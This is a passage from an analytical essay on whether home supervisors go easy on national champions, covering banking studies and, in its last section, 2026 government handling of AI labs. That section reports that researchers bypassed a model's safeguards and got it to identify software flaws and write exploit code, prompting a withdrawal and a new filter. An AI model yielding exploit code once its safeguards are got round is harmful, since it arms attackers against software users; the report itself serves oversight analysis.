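The ECB underestimated its workload and was short of staff at first. It gave the largest and most complex banks properly mixed teams from the start, but at some smaller banks everyone on the team except the head was a home supervisor. When Haselmann and colleagues compared only the banks that had mixed teams with those under national supervision, the rise in risk weights was 8.4 points instead of 7.1. Similarly, in euro-area balance sheets, the average risk weight of banks with mixed teams rose by 3.2 points more between 2012 and 2017 than that of ECB-supervised banks with mostly home staff. However, the banks with mixed teams were also far larger, with average assets of €656 billion against €44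 billion, so this difference could be another effect of size.

A further test compares German banks of similar size and complexity. A bank with a subsidiary in France gets French supervisors on its team, while a bank with a subsidiary in the United States gets no American supervisors. Risk weights rose by 2.2 points more at the banks whose teams had fewer Germans.

This is the most direct evidence that a supervisor's nationality matters, but it is not very solid. The share of home supervisors differed by only about 3 per cent between the two kinds of team, which seems too little to produce such an effect. Banks that expand within the euro area may also differ from those that expand outside it in ways that affect their risk weights. The paper is also inconsistent about which banks belonged to which group. In the text, banks with subsidiaries in the euro area have the smaller share of home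 supervisors, as the ECB's staffing rules imply, but a note to the results identifies the banks with the larger increase as those with subsidiaries outside it. The note is probably a mistake, but if it is correct, the result implies the opposite.

### The price of impartiality

Local supervisors may know more about a bank and its borrowers than a distant supervisor does. *The architecture of supervision* (2019) lists distance from the banks and less specialised staff as possible drawbacks of a central supervisor, and scale and a view of the whole sector as expected benefits. The mixed teams are an attempt to combine the local knowledge of home supervisors with the detachment of a foreign head.

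Haselmann and colleagues measured how the quality of the banks' models changed. They ranked borrowers from riskiest to safest by each model's estimates and checked how many of the companies that later defaulted were near the top. A score of 0 means the ranking was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect. The score fell from 0.63 to 0.61 for the large banks with mixed teams and rose from 0.52 to 0.58 for the small banks. The large banks' default estimates also became more alike, with their spread falling by 6 per cent relative to the small banks'.

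The paper concludes that the ECB treats banks more equally but knows less about them. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The decline in accuracy is small and reported without a margin of error, and the large banks' models remained better than the small banks' models. The fall in spread was concentrated among the safest borrowers. The same pattern would appear if the ECB had refused to accept very low estimates, which a well-informed supervisor might do out of caution.

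Large banks also cut their loans to a given company by about 10 per cent relative to small banks, and by more if the company had a high estimated risk of default. They reduced their holdings of low-rated corporate bonds by roughly two-thirds relative to small banks. Total lending in Germany did not fall, because small banks lent more. But companies that had depended entirely on large banks ended up with about 10 per cent less debt and 2.5 per cent fewer employees than companies that had depended on small ones. A national supervisor could have foreseen these effects, and might have tolerated low risk weights to avoid them rather than to please the banks.

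The ECB may not have caused all of the fall in lending. The largest banks also faced extra capital requirements in these years because of their importance to the financial system. When Haselmann and colleagues excluded those banks, the cut in lending to ordinary companies almost disappeared, and only the cut to risky ones remained. The extra requirements may therefore have caused the general reduction. But the remaining banks also had the supervisory teams with the most home supervisors, so their supervision may have changed less.

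Risky loans moved from banks with a strict supervisor to banks with a more lenient one. Small banks are easier to wind up if they fail, and spreading the risk among several of them might make the system safer. But small banks may also be worse at managing risk, and Haselmann and colleagues leave open which effect is larger.

Stricter supervision need not hurt the banks. Raunig and Sigmund, in *Restoring Confidence in Systemically Important Banks*, followed banks in sixteen euro-area countries from 2005 to 2019 and found that ECB supervision raised profits relative to assets, although it also raised operating costs. They attribute the higher profits mainly to greater confidence in the banks' soundness, which could make it cheaper for them to borrow. If so, national supervisors who were lenient with large banks to help them may not have helped them much.

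### Whether size or weakness attracts leniency

Haselmann and colleagues also tried to find out why national supervisors had been lenient. They reasoned that officials who hope for jobs in banking, or give in to lobbying, will favour large banks, which have more to offer. Officials who worry about the local economy will favour troubled banks, whose failure would hurt it. German banks with above-average loan losses reported almost the same risk weights and default estimates for a given company as healthier banks did. Only larger banks had an advantage, which the researchers took as a sign that supervisors were acting out of self-interest.

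That inference is premature. The test's definition of "troubled" covers about half of all banks, so the test could easily miss leniency that begins only when a bank is close to failing. Officials may also go easy on a large bank simply because it matters more to the local economy. Or the bank may employ enough modelling experts to win most arguments with its supervisor.

In an earlier episode, national supervisors did treat weak banks more leniently. In October 2011 the EBA told 61 large banks to raise their core capital from 5 to 9 per cent of risk-weighted assets by June 2012. National supervisors had to approve each bank's plan for reaching the target. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2020), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, compared 48 of these banks with 143 others that did not have to meet it.

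Both groups increased the capital they reported to supervisors by about 16 per cent between 2010 and 2012. The other banks increased their book equity, the owners' money shown in their accounts, by the same proportion, but the banks under pressure increased theirs by only 6 per cent. They made up most of the difference by shrinking the deductions that are subtracted from book equity to calculate capital. A bank must normally deduct assets that would be worth little in a crisis, such as goodwill, the premium it paid when it bought another company. A bank with equity of 100 and deductions of 30 has capital of 70, and cutting the deductions to 20 raises its capital to 80 without bringing in any money. The price of insurance against these banks' default did not fall relative to the others', which suggests that investors were not impressed.

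The practice was most pronounced at banks that had been short of capital, and bank size made no difference. It was also more common where national supervisors had more discretion and where credit was likely to become scarce, which suggests that the authorities were trying to protect domestic lending. The governments of Italy and Portugal, where banks inflated their capital the most, helped openly by underwriting special securities that counted as capital but not as book equity. Without those two countries, the average effect is no longer clear after controlling for other differences between banks, but the effect at weak banks remains.

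*Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest check on the German results, using 15 national credit registers with more than 280 million observations between 2012 and 2017. It measures lending instead of risk weights. Banks that came under the ECB lent less to companies that were already behind on their debts. For a company whose credit quality was one standard deviation worse, the reduction was about 8 per cent in countries hit hard by the sovereign debt crisis, such as Italy and Spain, and 5 per cent elsewhere. Unlike in the German study, lending to companies without overdue loans rose by 11 to 15 per cent. Banks in the Czech Republic and Romania, which are outside the euro area and kept their supervisors, showed no such changes.

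Altavilla and colleagues found that the effect was much stronger at banks with assets above about €300 billion, which is huge by European standards. It was no stronger at the largest bank in each country or at banks with many bad loans. It was stronger in countries whose public institutions the World Bank had rated as weaker before the transfer.

The three studies agree that national authorities were more lenient, but not about who benefited:

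| | Measure of leniency | More for large banks? | More for weak banks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haselmann and colleagues | Risk weights in Germany, 2012–2014 | Yes | No |
| Gropp and colleagues | Capital inflated on paper, 2010–2012 | No | Yes |
| Altavilla and colleagues | Lending to risky companies, 2012–2017 | Only for the very largest in Europe | No |

Some of the disagreement may come from timing. In 2011 weak banks had to find capital within months, during a debt crisis, and a refusal from their supervisor might have meant less credit for the whole country. The German study covers routine model approvals in calmer conditions, when no bank needed an emergency favour and the large banks had the most influence. If supervisors become more lenient in hard times, that would fit the American rotation study, but none of the three European studies tested this explanation directly.

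The finding about each country's largest bank is the hardest for a theory of national champions to explain. The largest bank in Slovakia or Lithuania is surely a champion at home, even if it is small by European standards. If national supervisors protected banks out of pride or because of their political connections, such a bank should have changed its lending noticeably once the ECB took over, but it did not. Altavilla and colleagues conclude that the ECB pays more attention than national supervisors did to the damage a giant bank could do across the euro area. On this view, national supervisors were neglecting harm abroad, which is different from favouring a champion, although either would hurt a foreign creditor.

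German data cannot separate these two explanations, because Germany's giant banks are also its national champions. Neither explains the 4-point rise at banks with less than €50 billion of assets very well, since such banks are neither famous nor dangerous to the rest of Europe. A simpler explanation fits better, which is that national supervisors had become used to their banks' models and the European Central Bank, as a newcomer, had not.

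### What else changed with the supervisor

Moving a bank's supervision to the ECB changed several things at once. The new supervisor was further away and answered to no single government, but it also had more resources, could compare similar banks in many countries, and had a reputation to establish. Any of these differences could have made it stricter.

Impartiality may not be the only reason for the change. Farnè and Vouldis examined bad loans at the euro area's 270 largest banks from 2014 to 2019 and, according to Central Banking's *SSM reduced large eurozone banks' risk-taking*, credit the reduction in risk to the central supervisor's more efficient organisation. Poor coordination between national authorities, the weakness modelled in *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision*, may also have played a part. Even Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2024), three of whom work at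 the ECB, do not attribute the whole effect to impartiality. *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking*, a later version of their 15-register study, lists supervisors' training, qualifications and numbers among the reasons for the ECB's effect, along with their incentives, including how many people a borrower's industry employs.

Haselmann and colleagues had only 14 banks to compare with the 29 that moved, all from one country. Many more would be hard to find. Raunig and Sigmund note that about 80 per cent of the banks that stayed with national supervisors use standard risk weights set by regulators, which leave a supervisor little room for favours. A study that included them would compare two methods of calculation as well as two supervisors.

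The study shows that BaFin and the Bundesbank were easier on large German banks than on small ones. All of these banks were domestic, so the results don't show whether the supervisors favored domestic banks or would have been lenient with any large bank. As with Credit Suisse, the supervisors were lenient even though a large bank's failure would have cost their own country a lot.

By 2017 large and small German banks were reporting similar risk weights for the same borrowers, but those weights were not necessarily correct. The ECB then spent several more years checking the models of the banks it supervised. According to the ECB (2021), this review produced more than 5,000 findings and added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets. That was a 12 per cent increase for the models examined, and it lowered the average capital ratio of the banks using such models by about 0.7 percentage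 points. The ECB had been responsible for most of these banks since 2014, so a distant supervisor with no national champion to protect had also, for years, accepted figures that were too low.

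## What the financial cases share and where they differ

Each of the four home supervisors had heard of serious problems at its company well before the collapse or scandal, and each used at least one of its powers late or not at all. The cases differ more on whether the supervisor favoured the company and who bore the harm.

| Company and home supervisor | Did it know? | Could it act? | Did it favour the company? | Who bore the harm? |
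|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsbanki (FME, Iceland) | Of excessive loans and the exposed branch, not of how bad the loans were | On lending limits and capital, but it could not take over a bank | It was lenient, but the clearer favours came from the government and central bank | Iceland, foreign lenders and, for years, the British and Dutch governments |
| Wirecard (BaFin, Germany) | Of detailed accusations, not of the missing cash | Strongly against traders, weakly on the accounts | Yes, in whom it chose to believe | Investors, many of them German |
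| Danske Bank (Danish FSA) | Of risky customers, not of the scale | Yes, though Estonia had the duty to inspect | No clear sign before 2014, some afterwards | Mostly people outside Denmark |
| Credit Suisse (FINMA, Switzerland) | Yes | Strongly on capital, weakly on managers | Yes on capital, no on liquidity | Switzerland at least as much as others |

Only the Danske case fits well with the explanation that home supervisors were lenient mainly because the losses fell abroad. Germany, Switzerland and Iceland all had strong selfish reasons to be strict.

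A supervisor's expectations may explain more. The expected loss *L* in the formula *hL* > *C* depends on how likely the supervisor thinks a failure is. Suppose a bank's failure would cost its home country 20 billion euros, and restraining the bank now would cost 1 billion. Even if the whole loss falls at home, the supervisor waits as long as it puts the chance of failure below 5 per cent. Overconfidence in a familiar company can therefore cause the same delay as indifference to losses abroad, and it also fits the cases in which the home country suffered badly.

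### What recurs and what does not

In three of the cases, home authorities discounted warnings from abroad. Iceland's central bank reassured the Bank of England, BaFin treated foreign critics of Wirecard as speculators, and the Danish supervisor passed Russia's concerns to Danske and accepted the bank's answer. Some distrust was reasonable, because the foreigners often had interests of their own. But BaFin and FINMA also went ahead over the objections of their own countries' central banks, so the problem may have been a reluctance to listen to any outsider, foreign or domestic.

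Two authorities shared responsibility in the same three cases, and each tended to assume that the other was checking. Credit Suisse had a single main supervisor, so it was at least clear who had granted the capital relief. Only Landsbanki and Wirecard grew so fast that they outgrew their supervisors within a few years. Danske and Credit Suisse were old, large banks whose supervisors were used to their size.

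Direct political pressure is not a common feature of these cases. Ministers helped choose Landsbanki's owners and FINMA's chair, and BaFin kept its ministry unusually well informed, but no inquiry documented an order to spare a company or reported that anyone had bribed a supervisor. This is only moderately reassuring, because such orders and bribes leave few traces.

Distrust of outsiders, shared responsibility and rapid growth could all cause trouble even at a company that no government cared about. Judging how much these factors explain requires looking at supervisors who had no champion to protect.

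### An office that lost its supervisors

In September 1983, a regional office that supervised savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans, moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and Arkansas no longer had enough influence in Congress to keep it, so the timing had nothing to do with the condition of the lenders. The relocation terms were poor, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors remained to cover almost 500 institutions in five states.

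*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared the federally chartered lenders in those states with similar ones elsewhere, which followed the same rules but kept their supervisors. By the end of 1985, the less supervised lenders' risky property investments had risen by about 7 percentage points of assets relative to the others, and these lenders had grown 15 to 21 per cent faster. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they made more use of items such as goodwill. Without such items, their capital fell by about 1 per cent of assets, at a time when the average savings institution had only about 3.5 per cent.

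Texas was having an oil and property boom, which could have produced the same pattern. But lenders in Arkansas, which had little oil, also took on more risk than lenders in neighbouring Missouri, whose supervisor had not moved. Commercial banks in the five states had different supervisors and showed no such change.

The risky investments grew faster than elsewhere until 1986, when other districts lent about 250 staff for a six-week round of inspections. These visitors knew nothing about the local lenders, but their work led to many enforcement actions and contributed to more than 500 criminal referrals. Local knowledge evidently mattered less than inspecting the lenders at all, though two years of neglect had probably left plenty of obvious problems to find.

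Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the episode caused 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. The lenders that failed were about three times as likely as failed lenders elsewhere to have been short of capital a year before they closed. To an outsider, their fast growth, flattering accounts and late closure would have looked like the result of protection, but the cause was a supervisory office that lacked staff.

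Iceland's thinly staffed FME is the closest parallel. Staff shortages explain much less about FINMA or BaFin. The American rotation study found no link between a state supervisor's budget and its leniency, which seems to contradict the Dallas result. Losing nearly all its staff probably affects a supervisor greatly, while ordinary differences in budget have little effect.

### Silicon Valley Bank

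Supervisors with far more staff can also be slow. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023. It had put much of its money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022, and 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. When it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities sales, customers withdrew $40 billion in a day and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion, according to a senators' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

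The Federal Reserve, the bank's primary federal supervisor, published a critical review of its own work that April. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that the bank's managers had failed to manage their risks, and that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew or done enough about those they did identify. Supervisors had started preparing an informal enforcement action more than seven months before the bank failed but never delivered it, as bankregblog notes in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. According to KQED, the review also blamed 2019 rule changes that exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and a policy shift that made supervisors less assertive.

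Starling, an outside firm, has since re-examined the case for the Fed. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, presented its first findings in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable* (Once, 2026) reports Starling's finding that staff knew or should have known of the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022. Examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and they were unsure who had authority to decide. Starling's second interim review found that staff had taken substantial action, but that this had not solved the problems because the Fed's Board in Washington and its regional banks shared authority (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*). The two findings are hard to reconcile without the full reports, and the Fed did not release the first report.

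The reviews disagree most about deregulation, in which both sides have a stake. Starling concluded that the 2018 law behind the looser rules was not a cause of the delays. Senators had already questioned the firm's independence because of its links to Randal Quarles, who designed the changes, and noted that Bowman had voted for them (Senate Banking Committee). The 2023 review came from Quarles's successor, who wanted stricter rules. But all the reviews found that supervisors had failed to get known problems fixed in time, and people on both sides of the political dispute accept this.

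Silicon Valley Bank was prominent in its region but was not a national champion. Its chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank, and the 2023 review did not mention this connection (Campbell (2026), in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). The board seat was a possible channel of regulatory capture, but none of the reviews' findings suggests that it influenced the examiners.

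Other banks' ratings suggest that the problem went well beyond one regional office. In *How (In)active was Bank Supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, Granja and Gopalan (2025) used confidential ratings from thousands of American examinations. Supervisors began to downgrade banks exposed to rising interest rates only in the second quarter of 2022, after large losses had appeared. Supervisors were no quicker to downgrade banks that relied on uninsured deposits.

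Supervisors also reacted differently to the same loss depending on how a bank classified its securities. Suppose a bond that cost 100 is now worth 85. If the bank classifies it as available for sale, the loss of 15 reduces the equity on its balance sheet. If the bank declares that it will hold the bond to maturity, the loss appears only in a footnote. Supervisors began responding to balance-sheet losses in the second quarter of 2022, but they responded to losses in the footnotes only after Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed.

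Granja and Gopalan did not find the gap between state and federal examiners, or any other significant difference between agencies. A more distant supervisor would probably have made the same mistake. Some evidence, though not strong, suggests that supervisors acted faster where local unemployment was low, which fits the idea that they hesitate when the local economy is weak.

### What supervisors know and what they then do

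*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 American examinations between 2000 and 2023 to test whether supervisors miss most failing banks. About 550 of the roughly 10,000 banks in the data failed.

| | All banks | Banks within five years of failure | Banks within a year of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CAMELS rating (5 is worst) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
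| Share rated 1 or 2 | 89% | 52% | 7% |
| Average days between examinations | 415 | 256 | 177 |
| Share of examinations led by a federal agency | 60% | 75% | 87% |

Supervisors nearly always know a bank is in trouble by the year before it fails. A simple rule based on their ratings would pick out about three quarters of the banks that fail within a year, while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 per cent of the others. This somewhat overstates their foresight, because supervisors usually decide when a bank closes and rate it badly first. The ratings are less accurate over longer periods, when simple measures from a bank's accounts predict failure better.

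Supervisors also act on what they know. More than 80 per cent of the banks that failed had received a public enforcement action from a federal agency, compared with about 35 per cent of the survivors. But only about a quarter of the failed banks had faced the most drastic kind, which restricts a bank's business and makes it raise new capital. The law allows such an action only once a bank's reported capital is very low, and reported capital often falls that far only shortly before the bank fails. Supervisors can make reported capital fall sooner by requiring a bank to correct its accounts. In the five years before failure, the typical bank's equity fell by about 9 per cent of assets, and roughly 4 percentage points of that came from revisions to figures the bank had already filed.

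Correia and colleagues then used the rotation between state and federal examiners to measure how strict supervision affects banks in a crisis. If state examiners had led a bank's last examination before Lehman Brothers failed, the next was due to be led by federal examiners, who would probably be tougher. Examiners soon had more troubled banks than they could handle and concentrated on those they had already downgraded, so an early federal examination affected a bank for years.

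Banks that drew the stricter supervisor were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4 per cent failed overall. When they failed, they did so about a year sooner, and the insurance fund's loss was smaller by about 9 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with an average loss of 23 per cent. So the more lenient supervisor left some banks open that a stricter one would have closed in the same condition. But strictly supervised banks also lent less, employed fewer people and had fewer branches, which are local effects a state supervisor would want to avoid. Correia and colleagues accept that some temporary forbearance may be right in a crisis.

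These results come from state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Nobody could run the same test on a bank like Credit Suisse, because such banks have no rotation of supervisors.

### The cases that never become scandals

The four companies are famous because supervision failed. When supervision works, few people outside a bank's town would remember its failure, and no parliament would open an inquiry into it. Of the 557 American commercial banks that failed from 2000 on, 529 closed on a Friday, the day the authorities prefer. In most cases another bank bought the failed one and usually took over all its deposits, insured or not.

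Studying only the cases that ended in scandal can make lenient supervision look more common than it is. As an invented example, suppose a hundred national champions get into trouble. The home supervisor is strict in 80 cases, of which 4 end in scandal, and lenient in the other 20, of which 10 end in scandal. Someone who studied only the 14 scandals would find leniency in 71 per cent of them, although supervisors were lenient in just 20 per cent of all cases.

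In ten of the lenient cases in the same example, the company recovered and nobody found out. A sample of scandals therefore misses leniency that happened to turn out well, even though it overstates how often supervisors in general are lenient.

The difficulty is even greater for home bias, because the scandals would look the same if foreign supervisors had also been lenient in 20 of the hundred cases. Foreign and supranational authorities make similar mistakes. Britain's FSA gave up control of Icesave's liquidity, Estonia's supervisor praised Danske's branch in 2009, and ESMA approved the short-selling ban. These failures get less attention because investigators start with the authority that had the main responsibility.

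Strict home supervisors are easy to find. In March 2020 Sweden's supervisor, Finansinspektionen, fined Swedbank, one of the country's largest banks, 4 billion kronor (about €360 million at the time) for poor control of money laundering in its Baltic subsidiaries. It also gave the bank a formal warning. The Swedish and Estonian supervisors had coordinated their investigations and announced their decisions on the same day. The facts were similar to those of the Danske case, in which the Danish supervisor had at first imposed no fine.

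The Swedbank case is good evidence that a home supervisor can punish a leading bank for harm done mostly abroad. It is weaker evidence that one will do so unprompted, because Swedish television had exposed the problem in 2019 and the Danske affair had shown how damaging such a scandal could be. Sweden was also among the countries that voted against the EBA's finding on Denmark, less than a year before its regulator fined Swedbank.

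The Federal Reserve went further in February 2018 and forbade Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017. Employees had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The cap remained until June 2025. The victims were mostly American, which gave the Fed a strong domestic reason to be firm, but it too acted well after the abuses had become public. Still, the Fed was tougher on Wells Fargo than on the smaller Silicon Valley Bank, which counts against the view that supervisors always go easiest on the most important companies.

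### How large home bias seems to be

Among small American banks, supervisors closer to the bank are somewhat more lenient. This finding is fairly secure because examinations follow a fixed schedule. The average difference is only a tenth of a rating grade, but Correia and colleagues' results imply that it can decide whether a bank survives a crisis.

The evidence on large banks is less firm. Germany's large banks needed roughly 15 per cent more capital for the same loans after the ECB took over their supervision, which suggests that their home regulator had favoured them substantially. But part of the change may reflect earlier leniency towards banks because of their size, or a new supervisor reassessing the same loans.

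No study has measured home bias towards a true national champion. The bias could be much larger than these averages, since the relief that FINMA gave Credit Suisse's parent bank eventually accounted for almost half of that bank's reported capital ratio. However, one concession cannot show what is typical, and the Wells Fargo and Swedbank cases are evidence against a larger bias.

The cause of home regulators' leniency is less certain than its size. Concern for local jobs and credit is the best-supported explanation, with evidence from both America and Europe. Lobbying probably also plays some part. Nearly all the evidence for national pride comes from the Wirecard files, and there is almost no evidence of corrupt bargains.

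A more distant supervisor would probably have refused the concession to Credit Suisse and might have enforced Landsbanki's lending limit. It would have had less reason to treat Wirecard's critics as foreign attackers, but it might still have missed the fraud. It would probably have changed little at Danske's Estonian branch before 2014, judging by Estonia's own inspections.

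## How governments have treated their own AI labs so far

The record up to December 2026 consists of episodes in which governments helped their labs, restrained them or dealt with them in secret. No government yet requires a licence for every frontier AI model, so nobody can count applications and refusals to see how often approval is a formality. No two authorities rule on the same model either, the way state and federal examiners both rule on a small American bank.

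Most of these episodes are American. Conner (October 2026) argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the United States was already licensing models in practice, though the White House denies it. The European Union has binding rules but no licence, and China registers chatbots before companies may offer them to the public.

### Europe's champions and the AI Act

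During negotiations over the EU's AI Act in 2023, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. That November, Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy had agreed to oppose this together. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

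France and Germany each had a young company to protect. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, both argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. That looks like a channel of capture, but both governments also wanted a European alternative to American suppliers and might have taken the same position without being asked. Italy joined them even though it had no comparable lab.

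The three governments got only part of what they wanted. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties, and the compromise of December 2023 included them. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office is responsible for enforcing them, so Mistral's home state does not supervise its compliance with them.

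The two champions, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, changed faster than the law did. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended the company as Europe's independent alternative. Later that year Aleph Alpha largely gave up competing to build the biggest models.

### Labs as national assets

Politicians have since become more open about treating labs as national assets. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron urged the French to download Mistral's chatbot instead of OpenAI's ChatGPT. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes President Donald Trump's promise to "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". Conner also wrote that article, for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration.

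Trump has also sought a public stake in American AI companies, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, June 2026). In July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was reportedly suggesting that the leading companies give American sovereign funds 5 per cent of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Altman soon said that reports of an OpenAI offer contained many inaccuracies. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House at that point, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

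A government that owned shares in a lab would profit from the releases it was supposed to examine. But these were proposals, and praising domestic companies doesn't commit a government to favoring them. In the same month that Trump talked of a stake, his administration took one American lab's best models off the market.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The administration responded with an executive order on 2 June. It told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release (Fortune, 2026). Section 3(c) states that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI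 Oversight* interprets this as rejecting an AI version of the American drugs regulator, but notes that the same section lays the groundwork for one, with a government benchmark for dangerous abilities.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards.

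Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

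Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It nonetheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts over 100 such companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide the next day.

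The Commerce Department acted on a critical report within days, whereas BaFin's first response to Wirecard's critics was usually to investigate them. The department's speed does not show that it examined the report well. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision to withdraw the model "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. If Anthropic's tests were right, the government withdrew the model over abilities that customers of competing labs already had.

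### An export licence for a chatbot

The order was a kind of licence requirement. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter became public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from everywhere. It also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The department's own export office wrote in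 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

Outsiders can partly copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. This is the best reply, but it is not a strong one, because the export rules do not treat ordinary software as released source code just because an expert could reconstruct the code with great effort. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

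The Commerce Department went ahead despite legal doubts, and Anthropic obeyed although it disagreed. In Iceland, by contrast, legal doubts may have helped keep the financial regulator, the FME, from enforcing its lending limit against Landsbanki.

The department acted severely for the sake of American security, and it regarded the model's foreign users as the danger, not as people to protect. Customers abroad lost the service without warning, and when the department relaxed the order, American organisations got Mythos back first.

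Hostility to Anthropic may have been another motive. Earlier in 2026 the Department of Defense had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. But even the Center for American Progress, which thinks the administration abuses its power, accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

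### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, two White House bodies, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the science and technology policy office, asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer, and that about 20 partners would get the model at first.

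OpenAI said in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, that it was complying because this was the best route to a general release, but that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. In an interview that day, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not name any (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*).

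The two cases are close enough in time to compare:

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier relations with the Pentagon | Labelled a supply-chain risk | Contract for classified systems |
| What the government did | Ordered a withdrawal three days after release | Requested a limited release beforehand |
| Known reason | A reported way round the safeguards | A wish to test security first |
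| Access in the meantime | Nobody for two weeks, then some American organisations (Mythos only) | About 20 approved partners |
| What the company changed | A new filter | "Many changes", not specified |
| Time until general release | 19 days (Fable) | 13 days |

The government made a request of OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, but gave Anthropic an order. This difference is consistent with favouritism between domestic labs, and the banking cases mostly lacked such a comparison between a favoured and an unfavoured company under the same authority. But the circumstances also differed. Fable was already in public use when the Amazon report arrived, so officials could no longer ask for a cautious launch. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to agree quickly. The delays were also fairly similar in length.

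### Approval that officials deny giving

American officials have described these decisions in contradictory ways. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post quoted by GovCon Wire that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 the "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

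That is true of the June order, which creates no duty to ask. It is less convincing as a description of the labs' position, since a company that declines a request now knows that Commerce may use export controls against it. Conner's term "de facto licensing" therefore seems fair, although it implies a more routine process than there was. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, probably described it more accurately as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as CyberScoop reports.

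Lutnick's post also combined two aims in one sentence: testing models for danger and helping American companies lead the world. His department has not explained which comes first when they conflict.

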